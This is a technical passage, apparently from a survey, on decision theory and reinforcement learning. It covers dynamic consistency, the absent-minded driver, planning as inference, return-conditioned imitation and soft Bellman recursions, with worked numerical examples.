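Exponential utility can also replace a variance penalty. For a normally distributed total, it equals the mean plus λ/2 times the variance (Marthe and colleagues leave out the 2), so λ = −6 matches the penalty in the coin example. The rewards in that example are not normally distributed, so the two objectives give different values. With λ = −6, the value at the start is 4 if the agent takes 4 after tails and about 4.12 if it takes 5, so the agent prefers the 5 both before and after the toss.

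The theorem concerns objectives for which backward induction works in every MDP. It may still work for other objectives in particular MDPs. In a deterministic MDP, for example, every objective that increases with the total reward leads to the same choices as the total reward itself.

Discounting complicates backward induction even for exponential utility. Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* that if each step multiplies later rewards by a factor γ below 1, the risk parameter shrinks by the same factor, from λ to γλ to γ²λ. A backward recursion still exists, but it has to use each step's own risk parameter, and the best action in a state can depend on the time even if the problem never ends.

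### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz studied agents whose preferences change with time. Suppose an agent values an immediate reward in full and any later reward at half, however late it comes. It can take 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after. Today these are worth 3 and 5, so it plans to wait for the 10. Tomorrow they will be worth 6 and 5, so it will take the 6.

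The agent with the variance penalty is in a similar position, although its formula never changes. Decision theorists distinguish three ways to handle this. To see how they differ, suppose the agent in the coin example can also choose, before the toss, to take a sure 3.9 instead of playing.

| Chooser | Before the toss | After tails | Score as judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plays, intending to take 4 | Takes 5 | 3.75 |
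| Sophisticated | Takes 3.9, expecting that it would take 5 after tails | | 3.9 |
| Resolute | Plays, intending to take 4 | Takes 4 | 4 |

The naive chooser makes the best decision available by its standards at the time, and it never has to predict its own behaviour. But it acts on plans it could have known it would abandon, and by its original standard it ends up worst of the three choosers.

Strotz recommended sophisticated choice to agents that cannot bind themselves, which means picking the best plan among those they will actually follow. In Peter Hammond's 1976 example, a potential addict would like to try a drug and then stop but, once they had tried it, would prefer to continue. A sophisticated chooser abstains. Backward induction is the natural method for sophisticated choice because it settles the later choices first. The objection is that a sophisticated chooser gives up value for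 no external reason. In the original coin problem, it would pay up to 0.25 to have the option of 5 removed, when it could get the same benefit for free by not choosing the 5.

McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, defends resolute choice, in which having settled on the best plan is itself a reason to carry it out. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, also has the agent carry out the plan, but argues that a risk the agent has borne still counts after it has passed. After tails, the agent should therefore evaluate both 4 and 5 together with the 4 that heads would have paid. The agent still prefers 4 in that comparison, so it is not tempted to take 5.

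The obvious reply is that heads can no longer happen, so it should not affect what the agent does now. Hammond developed this into a general argument in 1988 and updated it in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022). He proves that an agent can avoid consequences it could have foreseen regretting, in every finite decision tree, only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. If he is right, the fault lies in the variance penalty, and a rational agent does not need to be resolute. But the argument assumes that an agent in the middle of a tree should choose as if the tree had started there, which a resolute chooser denies.

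*Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* (Sarin and Wakker, 1994) derives independence from much weaker assumptions. Sarin and Wakker consider an ice-cream seller whose profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. An analyst can draw the tree with either the weather or the crowd first, and the order should make no difference. They prove that if the analyst also evaluates both trees backwards, replacing each later gamble with the sure amount the seller finds equally good, the seller's preferences must satisfy independence.

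With a variance penalty, backward evaluation can give a different score depending on which chance event comes first. Suppose the score is mean profit minus three times the variance, and the four combinations of weather and crowd are equally likely. Profit is 2 if it is warm with a big crowd, 0 if it is warm with a small one, and 1 whenever it is cold. With the weather first, the warm branch scores 1 − 3 = −2 and the cold branch scores 1, so the whole tree scores −0.5 − 6.75 = −7.25. With the crowd first, the big-crowd branch scores 0.75 and the small-crowd branch −0.25, and the whole tree scores −0.5. Someone who rejects the independence axiom therefore has to give up either backward evaluation, as Machina and McClennen do, or the idea that the order of chance events doesn't matter.

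Resolute choice in Machina's sense is also closer to ordinary expected utility than it first appears. In *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, Border and Segal (1994) proved that if the agent's preferences are smooth, they come arbitrarily close to expected utility after an event of low enough probability. In the coin example, if tails has probability p, taking 5 instead of 4 raises the mean by p and the variance by p(1 − p), so the score changes by p − 3p(1 − p). For small p this is about −2p, the same change as in an expectation that counts 4 as 4 and 5 as 2. This limit is relevant to long problems because an agent that has been through many chance events is always in an improbable branch.

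People's choices do not clearly fit any of these positions. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt et al., 2020) reports an experiment in which most participants who disliked unknown probabilities violated at least one of the principles. They were more likely to ignore events that could no longer happen than to keep to their plans. This is some evidence against resolute choice as a description of how people choose, but not against it as advice.

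If an agent can bind itself to the resolute plan, that plan is better by the agent's initial standard. Otherwise, sophisticated planning is the best it can do. Whether a rational agent can bind itself just by deciding to is still disputed. The question doesn't matter for an agent that maximises expected total reward, because all three kinds of chooser do equally well under that objective.

### The absent-minded driver

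The discussion so far assumes that the agent knows which decision it is facing. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver whose route has two intersections that look the same. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. At an intersection, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one.

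Backward induction on the true positions is trivial: exit at the second intersection, so continue at the first, and collect 4. The driver cannot carry this out, because the same rule has to apply at both. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1. If the driver continues with probability p each time, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3, so the best rule is to exit with probability 1/3. Choosing randomly in this way is strictly better than any fixed action. That never happens in an MDP whose state the agent can see.

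Suppose the driver adopts this rule and reaches an intersection. Over many trips, the driver would reach the first intersection every time and the second two-thirds of the time, so the probability of being at the first is 0.6. If the driver recalculates with this probability, and assumes that any new rule will also apply at the next intersection, the best choice is now to exit with probability 2/3. The original plan no longer looks optimal, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The only rule that still looks optimal when the driver recalculates in this way is to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of only 32/27, or about 1.19, at the start.

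In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is a paradox, because the driver controls only the present action and should take behaviour at the other intersection as given. Suppose the driver exits there with probability 1/3. Exiting now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the original plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call this assumption plausible but not compelling, because a driver who changes the rule now has some reason to expect to make the same change later in identical circumstances. Neither side disputes that exiting with probability 1/3 is the best rule to commit to in advance.

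A counter on the dashboard would raise the payoff from 4/3 to 4. This is state augmentation again, which the example deliberately rules out.

Checking a policy one decision at a time can also fail when the agent forgets. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and has forgotten its first choice by the time it makes the second. It receives a reward of 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times and 0 otherwise. Choosing left twice passes the check at each decision, because changing either choice alone reduces the reward to 0. Backward induction can't start either, because the best second action depends on the first, which the agent has yet to choose and will not remember.

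## Conditioning on success and the optimism it creates

The best-known form of planning as inference uses the same exponential as exponential utility, but derives it by conditioning on success at every step. The usual reference is Levine's tutorial. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticises the approach but describes the tutorial as its clearest statement.

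### The trajectory posterior

Each step gets an optimality variable Oₜ, which is 1 if the step went well and 0 otherwise. Levine makes the probability of a 1 equal to the exponential of the reward. When rewards belong to states, this is

p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ) = exp( R(sₜ) )

A probability can't exceed 1, so the formula works only if no reward is positive. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward always ensures this. In the example with SAFE, BRANCH and GAMBLE, that means subtracting 20 from each final reward. An outcome of 20 then counts as a success with probability 1, an outcome of 10 with probability about 1 in 22,000, and an outcome of 0 with probability about 1 in 485 million. The subtraction multiplies every trajectory's weight by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the posterior, and the calculations below leave it out.

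Before conditioning, the agent treats its own actions as random, with every action equally likely. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions. By Bayes' rule,

p(τ | all Oₜ = 1) ∝ [ P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) ] × exp( R(s₁) + … + R(sₙ) )

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the trajectory posterior. A trajectory gets a high probability if it is likely to happen, if it pays well, or both, and a high enough reward can make up for being very unlikely. The formula treats actions and chance events alike, as unknowns on which success is evidence.

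### The backward recursion

The agent needs a policy, so it has to turn this distribution over trajectories into probabilities for each action in each state. Adding up the weights of all trajectories would take far too long. Levine uses a standard inference algorithm that passes "messages" from the last step to the first. The message for a state is the total weight of everything that could still happen from there. If W is the logarithm of this weight, then W(s, n) = 0 after the last step, and before that

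W(s, a, t) = log Σ P(s′ | s, a) × exp[ R(s′) + W(s′, t + 1) ]

W(s, t) = log Σ exp[ W(s, a, t) ]

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The posterior probability of taking a in state s at time t is exp[ W(s, a, t) − W(s, t) ].

This kind of inference also works from the end to the start and takes about as much computation as backward induction. It replaces the maximum over actions with the log of a sum of exponentials, which is close to the maximum when one action is much better than the others. It also replaces the expected value over next states with the log of an average of exponentials, which one very good outcome can dominate even if it is improbable.

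In the running example, the log-weights of the three first actions are:

- SAFE: log( 2 × e⁶ ) = 6.7
- BRANCH: log( ½ × (e¹⁰ + 1) + ½ × (1 + e¹⁰) ) = 10.0
- GAMBLE: log( 2 × (0.1 × e²⁰ + 0.9) ) = 18.4

The factors of 2 appear because l and r lead to the same outcomes after SAFE and GAMBLE, so each outcome counts twice. The posterior probability of GAMBLE is 99.98%, although its expected reward is 2 and BRANCH offers 10. The agent responds so little to bad odds that GAMBLE would remain the most probable choice until its chance of paying 20 fell below about 1 in 44,000.

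### Why the agent counts on luck

Learning that things went well is evidence about everything that was uncertain, including what chance did. The believed probability of moving to s′ is therefore no longer the true one:

P(s′ | s, a, success) = P(s′ | s, a) × exp[ R(s′) + W(s′, t + 1) − W(s, a, t) ]

After GAMBLE, the true probability of getting nothing is 0.9. Conditioning on success lowers this to about 1 in 54 million. That posterior would be correct as a statement about the past, because someone who took GAMBLE and then got a success signal of this kind almost certainly won the 20. But an agent that uses it to forecast the outcome of GAMBLE will be far too optimistic.

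A standard identity shows how much luck the agent allows itself. For any values V(s′),

log Σ P(s′) × exp V(s′) = the maximum over q of { Σ q(s′) V(s′) − D(q ‖ P) }

The right-hand side describes an agent that can choose the probabilities q of the next states, but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence of q from the true probabilities. Levine similarly explains the problem as an assumption that the agent controls the dynamics as well as its actions, subject to a penalty. The penalty for making GAMBLE certain to succeed is log(1/0.1), or 2.3, so the agent values GAMBLE at 20 − 2.3 = 17.7. Counting both second actions adds another 0.7.

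One can also describe the same choice without mentioning beliefs about luck. The weights come from the true transition probabilities and measure the average of exp(total reward). As Tolpin points out, this is the objective of a risk-seeking agent with exponential utility, here with λ = 1. GAMBLE is the best way to make the invented observation equal 1. It succeeds about one time in ten, while BRANCH followed by the right second action succeeds about one time in 22,000. On this description, the agent is right about chance but pursues an event whose probability is a bad substitute for expected reward.

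### Changing the reward scale

The optimism depends on the scale of the rewards, which here are 10 and 20. Multiplying every reward by a larger number before exponentiating makes the optimism worse, because the penalty for assuming that GAMBLE pays off stays at 2.3 while the benefit grows. Doubling the rewards raises the odds of GAMBLE against BRANCH from about 4,400 to 1 to about 97 million to 1. As the scale increases, the agent comes to judge each action by its best possible outcome.

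Lowering the scale helps only within limits. These are the posterior probabilities of the first action:

| Rewards multiplied by | SAFE | BRANCH | GAMBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35.1% | 34.4% | 30.5% |
| 0.1 | 34.2% | 34.9% | 30.8% |
| 0.2 | 23.9% | 30.2% | 45.8% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

BRANCH comes out on top only if the multiplier is between about 0.08 and 0.14, and then only just. Below that range the agent favours SAFE. When rewards are this small, success says little about which second action the agent took, so the agent treats its own later choice as close to random, and BRANCH is worth only 5 if the second action is random. A single number is doing two jobs: it sets how much the agent relies on luck, and also how well it expects to choose later on. (Holding the believed dynamics at their true values removes the first effect and leaves the second.)

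Something like the SAFE result may have shown up in experiments. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) compares plain conditioning with a version that corrects for optimism. One test was a maze with random transitions, where the rewards ranged from −1 to 1 and the agent could also take a safe 0.33. Plain conditioning took the safe option in all 200 episodes, although an agent that first looked up which goal was the right one could earn 1 every time. The corrected version didn't look it up either and averaged 0.18. In a second test, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it. Plain conditioning succeeded in 4% of episodes and the corrected version in 89%. This large difference isn't a clean measure of optimism about chance, because the agent also had to deal with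 a layout it couldn't see.

### Without chance

If every action has only one possible result, the average of exponentials has a single term. The logarithm cancels the exponential, which leaves

W(s, a, t) = R(s′) + W(s′, t + 1)

This is the step from backward induction, and the optimism is gone. The sum over actions remains, and it slightly favours first actions that leave many good options. Suppose one action leads to a choice between 10 and 0, and another to a reward of 9.5 whatever the agent does next. Their log-weights are 10.0 and 10.2, so the agent prefers the second. With all rewards doubled, the log-weights are 20.0 and 19.7, and it prefers the first. In a deterministic problem, then, a larger reward scale brings the agent closer to backward induction, whereas in the running example it pushes the agent towards GAMBLE. (The single most probable trajectory in a deterministic problem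 is an optimal plan at any scale.)

Chance is also harmless if it affects every option in the same way. If the agent receives a random bonus at the end, and its actions don't affect the distribution of that bonus, the weight of every action is multiplied by the same factor.

### Agents that imitate high returns

Some machine learning systems condition on success without computing any messages. They learn from recorded behaviour to predict which action the agent took, given the state and the return that followed. The user then gives the trained system the current state and a high return, and carries out the action it predicts. *RvS* (2021) places many such methods in one framework. The best known is the Decision Transformer, which uses the same type of neural network as language models.

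With unlimited data, the system learns

π(a | s, g) = b(a | s) × p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)

where g is the requested return and b is the policy that produced the recordings. This is Bayes' rule again, with "the return was g" as the evidence in place of the optimality variables.

Suppose the recordings come from an agent acting at random in the running example. A request for 20 always produces GAMBLE, the only action that ever led to 20, and the average result is 2. A request for 10 produces BRANCH and then the correct second action. So conditioning can give the optimal policy here if the user knows to ask for 10.

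Two papers from 2022 were among the first to examine this failure closely. In the simplest task in *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022), one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. In data from random actions, a third of the runs that earned 1 used the second action. An agent that imitates all the runs that earned 1 therefore takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, and more data would not change this.

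They also built two harder tasks. One is Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half of the recorded games came from a player that always used that column and hoped the opponent wouldn't block it. The other task is a shortened version of the sliding-tile game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. Paster and colleagues compared a Decision Transformer with a method that estimates values (CQL) and with their own method, ESPER. The best possible score in each task is 1:

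| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The 0.8 figure for Connect Four is doubtful because the paper's text gives a maximum of 0.2 for return conditioning, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. In 2048, return conditioning did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 250,000.

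ESPER sorts the recordings into groups so that a recording's group doesn't help predict how chance events turned out. It then labels each recording with its group's average return and trains a policy conditioned on those labels. In the gambling task, a group might contain all runs with the same action, so lucky and unlucky gambles get the same low label.

Consistent with the diagnosis above, Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way achieves the requested goal every time if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the probabilities of the next states unchanged, given the history so far. An agent can fail this strict test and still choose the best available action, because even the best action may not guarantee any particular outcome.

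Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, put limits on the damage. Suppose that each action has a usual result, which fails to occur with probability at most ε, and that the requested return occurs in a fraction α of the recordings. If the request goes down by the amount already earned as the agent proceeds, the agent falls short of it on average by at most

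ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where H is the number of steps. With no chance at all, ε is zero and the agent gets what it asks for. It is then optimal if the request equals the best possible return and the data contain examples of it. With a little chance, the shortfall can still be large, because rare returns have a small α.

Sometimes no target return makes the agent act optimally. In one example, the only returns are 0 (failure) and 1 (success). Suppose a good action succeeds 99% of the time but makes up only 1% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 1% of the time and makes up the other 99%. Each action then accounts for half of the successes, so an agent conditioned on a return of 1 takes each action half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, whereas always taking the good action would succeed 99% of the time.

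Their experiments with neural networks, however, used deterministic tasks, so the results are not evidence about luck. Return conditioning did worse on most of the datasets than methods based on dynamic programming, the family that includes backward induction. It did especially badly on mazes where a good route had to combine parts of different recordings. If one recording shows how to reach a junction and another shows the way from there to the goal, a method that works backwards can join them, but a method that uses only whole recordings may never find the complete route. An agent that knows its dynamics doesn't have this problem, because it can compute the posterior over all trajectories, recorded or not.

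### Success conditioning as an improvement step

Despite these results, the basic method of collecting attempts, keeping the successes and imitating them is widely used. For example, developers of language models have a model write many answers and then train it further on the good ones. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asks what problem the method solves if it doesn't find the optimal policy.

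His answer is that it makes the largest improvement available within a certain distance of the old policy. "Improvement" here means how much the new choices raise the probability of success if the agent goes back to the old policy after each one, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. The distance between the new policy π and the old policy π₀ in a state is the chi-squared divergence,

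χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(a) × [ π(a) / π₀(a) − 1 ]²

averaged over the states in successful runs. The user doesn't choose the limit on this distance. It depends on how much the probability of success varies between the actions the old policy takes. Russo measures this by the variance of the success probability divided by the square of its mean, and proves that in every state it equals both the distance moved and the relative improvement.

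Exact success conditioning never lowers the probability of success, but it may barely raise it. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the old policy picks between them with equal probability, the new policy picks them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The overall success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always picking the better action.

This guarantee is compatible with an agent that picks GAMBLE because it covers the probability of success, and whether that is worth improving depends on what counts as success. For rewards between 0 and 1, Russo counts each run as a success with probability equal to its reward, much as Toussaint and Storkey did. The probability of success then equals the expected reward.

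Dividing the rewards in the running example by 20 puts them in this range. If the agent starts by acting at random, SAFE succeeds 30% of the time, BRANCH 25% and GAMBLE 10%. These are the results of repeated conditioning:

| Policy | SAFE | BRANCH | GAMBLE | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.3 |
| After one round | 46% | 38% | 15% | 6.9 |
| After two rounds | 40% | 56% | 4% | 8.0 |
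| After ten rounds | 1% | 99% | 0% | 9.95 |

After the first round, the policy favours SAFE, because the second actions that follow BRANCH in the data are random. But the agent also learns in that round to choose l in L and r in R, so from then on BRANCH succeeds half the time and the policy gradually shifts to it. Repeated conditioning reaches the same policy as backward induction here, without exponentials or a backward pass. It is not guaranteed to do so in general, and Russo notes that progress can stall if the policy stops trying some actions.

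Many exponential methods multiply each action's old probability by exp(βQ), where Q is the action's estimated value and the user chooses β. This update comes from a penalty on KL divergence. Success conditioning instead multiplies the old probability by the action's success rate divided by the average success rate, with nothing to set. It also limits increases in the probability of rare actions more tightly. Under a fixed limit on chi-squared divergence, an action with an old probability of δ can rise only to about √δ, compared with about 1/log(1/δ) under a limit on KL divergence. Ignoring constants, a one-in-a-million action could rise to 0.1% under the chi-squared limit and 7% under the KL limit.

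Russo distinguishes his hard success event from the exponential weighting of trajectories in Levine's model. But an optimality variable is also a yes-or-no event, so the theorem applies to it and guarantees that conditioning on it raises the average of exp(reward). In the running example, conditioning changes the behaviour from random actions to GAMBLE, which raises this average but lowers the expected reward from 4.3 to 2.0.

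Requesting a return above some threshold also replaces the real objective, which can help or hurt. Russo considers 100 slot machines, one of which reliably pays about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. A fairly high threshold identifies the reliable machine much faster than the faithful labels would. If the threshold is too high, though, the volatile machines pass it more often than the reliable one does, and the new policy is worse than the old one.

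The case for conditioning is strongest where chance plays no part between one action and the next. Successful runs contain both good actions and what Russo calls "lucky draws", and a policy that imitates them can repeat only the actions. A deterministic environment has no such luck, so the new policy visits each state as often as the successful runs it learned from. Text generation is deterministic in this sense, since each new word is simply added to the text so far. Training is also simple, because it needs only prediction. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues used 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand manipulating a pen, the Decision Transformer beat both of the dynamic programming methods they tried. Conversation differs from writing a single answer because the model does not control the other person's replies, and Paster and colleagues list it among the tasks where return conditioning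 is likely to go wrong.

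## Holding the dynamics fixed: soft versions of backward induction

An agent that conditions on success goes wrong because it revises the probabilities of chance events along with those of its own actions. Levine's repair lets inference revise only the actions. It looks for the distribution over trajectories that comes closest to the trajectory posterior while keeping the true transition probabilities:

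q(τ) = [ P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) ] × [ π(a₀ | s₀, 0) × … × π(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁, n − 1) ]

Only the policy π is free to vary. This is an example of structured variational inference, which replaces a posterior with the nearest member of a restricted family of distributions.

### Deriving the soft Bellman equation

Let the target p be the trajectory posterior with every reward divided by a positive number α, the policy temperature. Both q and p contain the same transition probabilities, so these cancel in the log(q/p) inside the KL divergence, leaving

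α D(q ‖ p) = −E[ total reward ] − α E[ sum of the entropies of π at each step ] + a constant

The nearest distribution therefore comes from the policy that maximises expected reward plus α times the entropy of its actions. (The entropy of the states, which matters in active inference, does not appear.)

This can be solved from the last decision backwards. Suppose an agent is in a state where each action a has the value Q(a). For any action probabilities π(a),

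Σ π(a) × [ Q(a) − α log π(a) ] = α log Σ exp( Q(a)/α ) − α D(π ‖ π′)

where π′(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes when π = π′. The best the agent can do is thus the log-sum-exp term, which becomes the value of the state. Working back one step at a time gives

Q(s, a, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s′) + V(s′, t + 1) ]

V(s, t) = α log Σ exp[ Q(s, a, t)/α ]

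π(a | s, t) = exp[ ( Q(s, a, t) − V(s, t) )/α ]

with V(s, n) = 0. The first two lines are the soft Bellman equation. The first is the same as in backward induction, with an ordinary average over next states. The second replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth version of it.

In the running example with α = 1, SAFE is worth 6.7, BRANCH 10.0 and GAMBLE 2.7. The agent chooses BRANCH 96.4% of the time, and its expected reward is 9.85 out of a possible 10. The trajectory posterior gave GAMBLE a probability of 99.98%.

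The new distribution approximates that posterior poorly. The KL divergence between them is 8.4, because the posterior puts almost all its probability on winning the 20 and no policy can make that outcome so likely. Ordinarily in variational inference, one would want a richer family of distributions to get closer to the posterior. Here, a family that also allowed altered transitions would match the posterior exactly and bring back the choice of GAMBLE. Keeping the transitions fixed makes the inference worse but improves the decision, so its justification has to come from the decision problem, in which agents choose their actions but not their luck. Levine calls the departure from plain probabilistic inference "perhaps a bit unsatisfying".

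### Maximum causal entropy

The same recursion had already appeared in work on predicting behaviour. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, consider an observer who has watched someone act and wants to predict what they will do next. The observer knows some averages, such as how often a driver uses motorways, but many policies would reproduce them. The traditional advice is to pick the highest-entropy distribution that matches these averages, since it assumes the least beyond the data.

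With chance in the picture, it matters which entropy one maximises. The ordinary conditional entropy of the actions given the states treats the whole run of states as known, including those that come after the action. Causal entropy conditions each action only on what has happened so far:

H(A ‖ S) = Σ H(Aₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ, A₀, …, Aₜ₋₁)

where each term is the average uncertainty left about the action at time t. In the running example, the state at the second decision always reveals the first action. The conditional entropy of the first action is therefore zero whatever the policy, while its causal entropy can be as high as log 3, or 1.1.

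Suppose someone has bet on ten coin tosses and won seven. A model in which a bet may depend on the result of its toss can reproduce this record by matching the bets to the results. In a causal model, each bet must be independent of the toss that follows, so the model predicts wins half the time and the extra two are due to luck. Conditioning on success makes a similar mistake to the first model, except that it makes the result of the toss depend on the bet.

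Ziebart and colleagues show that the policy with the highest causal entropy obeys the soft Bellman equation with α = 1. Its rewards are the weights that make the policy reproduce the observed averages. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same recursion by setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero. An earlier method by Ziebart and others treated future states as unknowns to infer and summed over them. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the causal version removes a "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment's randomness, which prevents policies from seeking out states merely because they are unpredictable.

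In one test, Ziebart and colleagues generated five imperfect attempts at hovering a simulated helicopter, each 100 steps long, and tried to recover the cost function behind them. A rival method that assumes the demonstrations are optimal did badly, because no cost function makes these flights optimal. The controller built from the cost function the causal entropy model recovered did at least as well as the demonstrations.

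They also prove that, among policies that predict actions from the past alone, theirs has the smallest worst-case error, measured by the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to what happened. This is a good reason to use the soft policy to predict someone whose rewards are uncertain, but not for an agent that knows its own rewards to act at random.

### When the favoured action is still wrong

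The entropy bonus can change which action comes out on top, as well as how often the agent takes it. Suppose the first decision leads for certain to one of two states, each offering 100 actions. In state A one action is worth 10 and the other 99 are worth 0. In state B all 100 are worth 9. An agent that maximises reward goes to A. With α = 1, the soft values are

- A: log( e¹⁰ + 99 ) = 10.0
- B: log( 100 × e⁹ ) = 13.6

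and the agent goes to B 97% of the time. It would have made few mistakes in A, where it would take the good action 99.6% of the time. It prefers B because there it can choose completely at random without losing anything, and the objective pays it 4.6 for doing so. The ranking becomes correct only when α log 100 is less than 1, which means α below about 0.217.

The bonus depends on how one lists the actions. If someone splits a single action into 100 labels for the same movement, the value of the state rises by 4.6α although nothing about the world has changed. A common remedy is to replace the entropy with a penalty on the KL divergence from some default policy π₀, which changes the value to

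V(s, t) = α log Σ π₀(a | s) × exp[ Q(s, a, t)/α ]

Splitting an action now does no harm as long as its default probability is split in the same way. But in the example with A and B, a uniform default subtracts 4.6 from both values, leaving A at 5.4 and B at 9, so B still has the higher value.

That may even be the right answer for an agent with limited time to think. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), Ortega and Braun assume that moving from a default to a more definite choice takes effort. The cost of this effort depends only on probabilities, adds up when the agent narrows its options in stages, and is higher for less probable options. It must then be proportional to −log(probability). Finding the one good action among 100 therefore has a cost of 4.6α, while B requires no search. An agent that takes the good action half the time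 by default would value A at 9.3 and prefer it to B.

So whether B is a mistake depends on whether α stands for a real cost. If the task is to maximise expected reward and computation has no cost, B is a mistake.

In the running example, BRANCH remains the most probable first action until α reaches about 12.2, after which SAFE overtakes it. As α grows, the agent's second action becomes more random, which lowers the average reward from BRANCH. At α = 20 the agent would choose the matching second action in L or R only 62% of the time, so BRANCH would earn an average of 6.2. This is still more than the 6 from SAFE, but the second action after SAFE can be completely random, and the larger bonus for that randomness outweighs the difference in reward.

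The threshold of 12.2 is the reciprocal of a lower limit found earlier. Under the trajectory posterior, BRANCH ranked first only when the multiplier on rewards was between about 0.08 and 0.14, and 1/12.2 is about 0.08. Holding the dynamics fixed removes the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged.

### The limit as α goes to zero

Levine states that the soft solution approaches the ordinary optimum as α goes to zero. The proof is short, and it also shows how small α has to be. For any N numbers x₁, …, x_N,

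max x ≤ α log Σ exp( x/α ) ≤ max x + α log N

The sum is at least its largest term, which gives the left-hand side, and at most N times that term, which gives the right-hand side.

Let N be the largest number of actions in any state, and let V\* and Q\* be the values from backward induction. After the last step both kinds of value are zero. Suppose that at time t + 1 the soft value of every state lies between V\* and V\* + α(n − t − 1) log N. Averaging over next states preserves these limits, so the soft value of every action at time t lies between Q\* and Q\* + α(n − t − 1) log N. Taking the soft maximum adds at most another α log N. By induction,

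V\*(s, t) ≤ V(s, t) ≤ V\*(s, t) + α(n − t) log N

and both sides meet at V\* as α goes to zero.

The policy converges too. If action a has a shortfall of Δ, meaning that its value is Δ below the best in that state, then

π(a | s, t) ≤ Nⁿ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ × exp( −Δ/α )

For any positive Δ this goes to zero. Actions tied for best keep a probability of at least 1/Nⁿ⁻ᵗ, so the limiting policy uses all of them. It therefore satisfies even the overly strict version of the characterisation theorem that Da Costa and colleagues published.

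The same limits guarantee that the best action is the most probable one whenever

α × (n − t − 1) × log N < the gap between the best action and the next best

With a gap of 1, one later decision and 100 actions, this again gives α below 0.217, so the example with A and B is about as bad as a problem of that size can be. In the running example, where N is 3 and the gap is 4, the ranking is guaranteed to hold for α below about 3.6, but it actually holds up to 12.2.

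An agent that acts on the soft policy also loses some reward through randomness. Its loss is at most αn log N, because the total entropy of its choices can't exceed n log N. In a problem with 1,000 steps and 10 actions, this bound guarantees a loss below 1 only if α is below about 0.0004. This is a worst case, but a temperature that is harmless over a few steps may not be harmless over many. Taking the most probable action instead of sampling removes this direct loss, but it doesn't correct a ranking that the entropy bonus has reversed.

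### One recursion with two parameters

Soft planning treats actions with a log-sum-exp and chance with a plain average. The trajectory posterior uses exponentials for both. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, cover these cases and several others by giving every node of a decision tree its own temperature. With one parameter for all decisions and another for all chance events, and leaving out their default probabilities for actions, the recursion is

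V(s, t) = α log Σ exp[ Q(s, a, t)/α ]

Q(s, a, t) = (1/λ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) × exp( λ[ R(s′) + V(s′, t + 1) ] )

Here λ is the risk parameter from exponential utility. These are the values of the first actions in the running example for various settings:

| α | λ | Method | SAFE | BRANCH | GAMBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | → 0 | Backward induction | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | → 0 | Soft planning | 6.7 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
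| → 0 | 1 | Exponential utility | 6 | 10 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 1 | Trajectory posterior | 6.7 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| → 0 | → −∞ | Minimax | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| → 0 | → +∞ | Best case | 6 | 10 | 20 |

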